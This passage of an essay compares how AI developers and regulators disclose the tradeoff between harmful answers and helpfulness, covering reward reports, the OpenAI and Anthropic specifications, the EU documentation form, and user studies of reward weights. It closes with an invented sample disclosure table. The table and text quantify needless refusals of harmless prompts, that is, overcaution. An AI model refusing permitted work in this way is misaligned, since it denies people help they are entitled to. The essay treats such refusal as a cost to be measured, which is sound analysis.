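The closest proposal is the Reward Report, introduced in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022). Designers use it to record what a system optimises for and which assumptions they made, and they update it as the system changes. The template includes the system's owner, relevant dates, a contact for feedback and the intent behind the optimisation. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to state what evidence would challenge their assumptions, and they wrote an example report for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), recommends writing a report before deployment so that the people concerned can debate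 the design. A penalty weight or a budget would fit in such a report, but the reports are voluntary.

Large developers publish documents about intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its public specification as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI tries to leave out the exact training recipe, which would include any penalty weight or cost budget, because the recipe may change when the desired behaviour does not. It publishes the rules so that readers can tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and so that it has to make any change to the rules explicit. These reasons are close to the argument of Ramirez and colleagues.

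OpenAI also publishes scores for how well its models comply with each section of the specification. These scores resemble violation rates on a named prompt set, but a reader needs a stated minimum to call any score a failure.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. People can debate that wording, but they can't tell from it how much helpfulness OpenAI would give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

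Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly lists factors for the model to weigh in overall judgments, along with a few hard constraints on what it should never do. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify, but thinks they also have drawbacks, such as failing to anticipate some situations. Its approach may well produce better answers in unusual cases, but it makes the model's judgments harder to challenge, because a user who thinks the model weighed the factors badly has no stated weights to appeal to. OpenAI's specification is written mainly for people, while Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for the model and warns that it favours precision over accessibility. Anthropic also promises to report departures from its intentions, for example in its models' system cards.

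For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review five to 20 prompts each and rank four possible responses to every prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Politics is also among the more debatable harm categories in Safe RLHF, so a single budget covering all 14 categories would hide at least one choice on which the public is known to differ.

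OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the results and postponed or rejected others. But participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Nobody asked them how many extra refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer, which is what a weight or a budget determines.

European rules go further, because they give authorities access to information the public doesn't get. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out three measures for signatories to meet their transparency obligations under the EU's AI Act. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* has a field, with a recommended length of 400 words, for a general description of training, including the key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Another field, of about 200 words, is for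 how and why the developer made the key choices.

The form has no field for a penalty weight or a limit on harm. A developer could write something like its sample answer, which includes training on human preferences to align the model with human values, without revealing anything about the tradeoff. But developers who can estimate the energy used for training must report it in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures.

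Both descriptions are for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive them only when the AI Office requests them and must keep them confidential. Neither users nor companies that build products on the model receive them through the form. An authority could presumably ask for more detail about the harm tradeoff, but an affected user would still have no description to challenge.

The code also has a safety and security chapter, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says these developers commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. They must also arrange independent external evaluations. These commitments are closer to a stated limit, but they concern large-scale risks, and the developer decides what is acceptable.

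### The missing user study

No study found so far asks people to use or interpret both a penalty weight and a limit. Experiments on related tasks suggest that weights are hard to work with, but they provide little evidence about whether limits are easier.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to set reward weights for simulated grid worlds. They worked faster and got better results when they chose weights for each world separately than when they looked for one set that suited every world. This fits the complaint that a weight chosen for one task may not suit another.

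*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had people tune the reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The weights they chose varied widely, especially those for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. Some of that variation may be harmless, since doubling every weight leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Still, the variation suggests that a reader can't easily tell from one weight how much its designer cared about crashes.

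*Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) tested a limit with 11 professional designers, who chose colours for advertisements. In one condition, the software kept the click-through rate at the required level while the designers followed their own taste. In the other, it didn't control the rate. The study compared a limit with no limit, so it doesn't show whether a limit is easier to use than a weight.

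Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people two versions of a company's disclosure and asking which allows more harm, and how much more. From one version to the other, the weight could fall from 2 to 1.5, the budget could move from −3 to −2, or the permitted violation rate could rise from 1% to 2%. I expect most people would get the direction right for the violation rate, but many would get it wrong for the budget because −2 may look smaller than −3.

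### A worked disclosure record

A useful record would include the limit, the result, the main hidden choices and a few points on the tradeoff curve. The details here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Responses must not give working quantities or wiring for a device meant to injure people |
| Limit | At most 1% of responses to the prompt set |
| Prompt set | 4,000 prompts, half from real users and half from red-teaming; 3,000 are public and 1,000 are for auditors only |
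| Judges | Three outside raters per response; a second panel reviews every response that any rater flags |
| Result | 22 violations, or 0.55%; with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.8% |
| Needless refusals | 120 refusals of 2,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, or 6%, against a limit of 8% |
| Training | Indicator cost, budget of 0.5%, final multiplier of 6 |
| Looser candidate | 1.4% violations, 4% needless refusals |
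| Stricter candidate | 0.2% violations, 13% needless refusals |
| Changes since the last version | Same limit; 500 new prompts about drones. The previous model scores 0.6% on the old prompts and 0.9% on the new set |
| Challenges | A named team replies within 30 days and publishes its reasons |

If the developer had used a fixed weight, only the training entry would need to change, perhaps to "penalty weight of 6, chosen after four runs". The training budget is stricter than the public limit because a model that only just meets its budget in training could easily exceed it on new prompts. If the auditors hold back 1,000 prompts, the developer's training team can't tune the model to the whole test.

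Testing the previous model on both prompt sets makes it harder for a developer to hide a relaxed standard. Without the old model's score of 0.9% on the new set, the public might think the model had barely improved, from 0.6% to 0.55%. The same comparison would also expose a developer who had replaced hard prompts with easy ones.

An association of fireworks technicians could use this record to ask how many of the 2,000 harmless prompts are about pyrotechnics, or to dispute the labels on particular responses. It could also argue for the looser candidate, which refuses 40 fewer harmless prompts, but it would then have to defend raising the limit above 1% and accepting 34 more violations on the test set.
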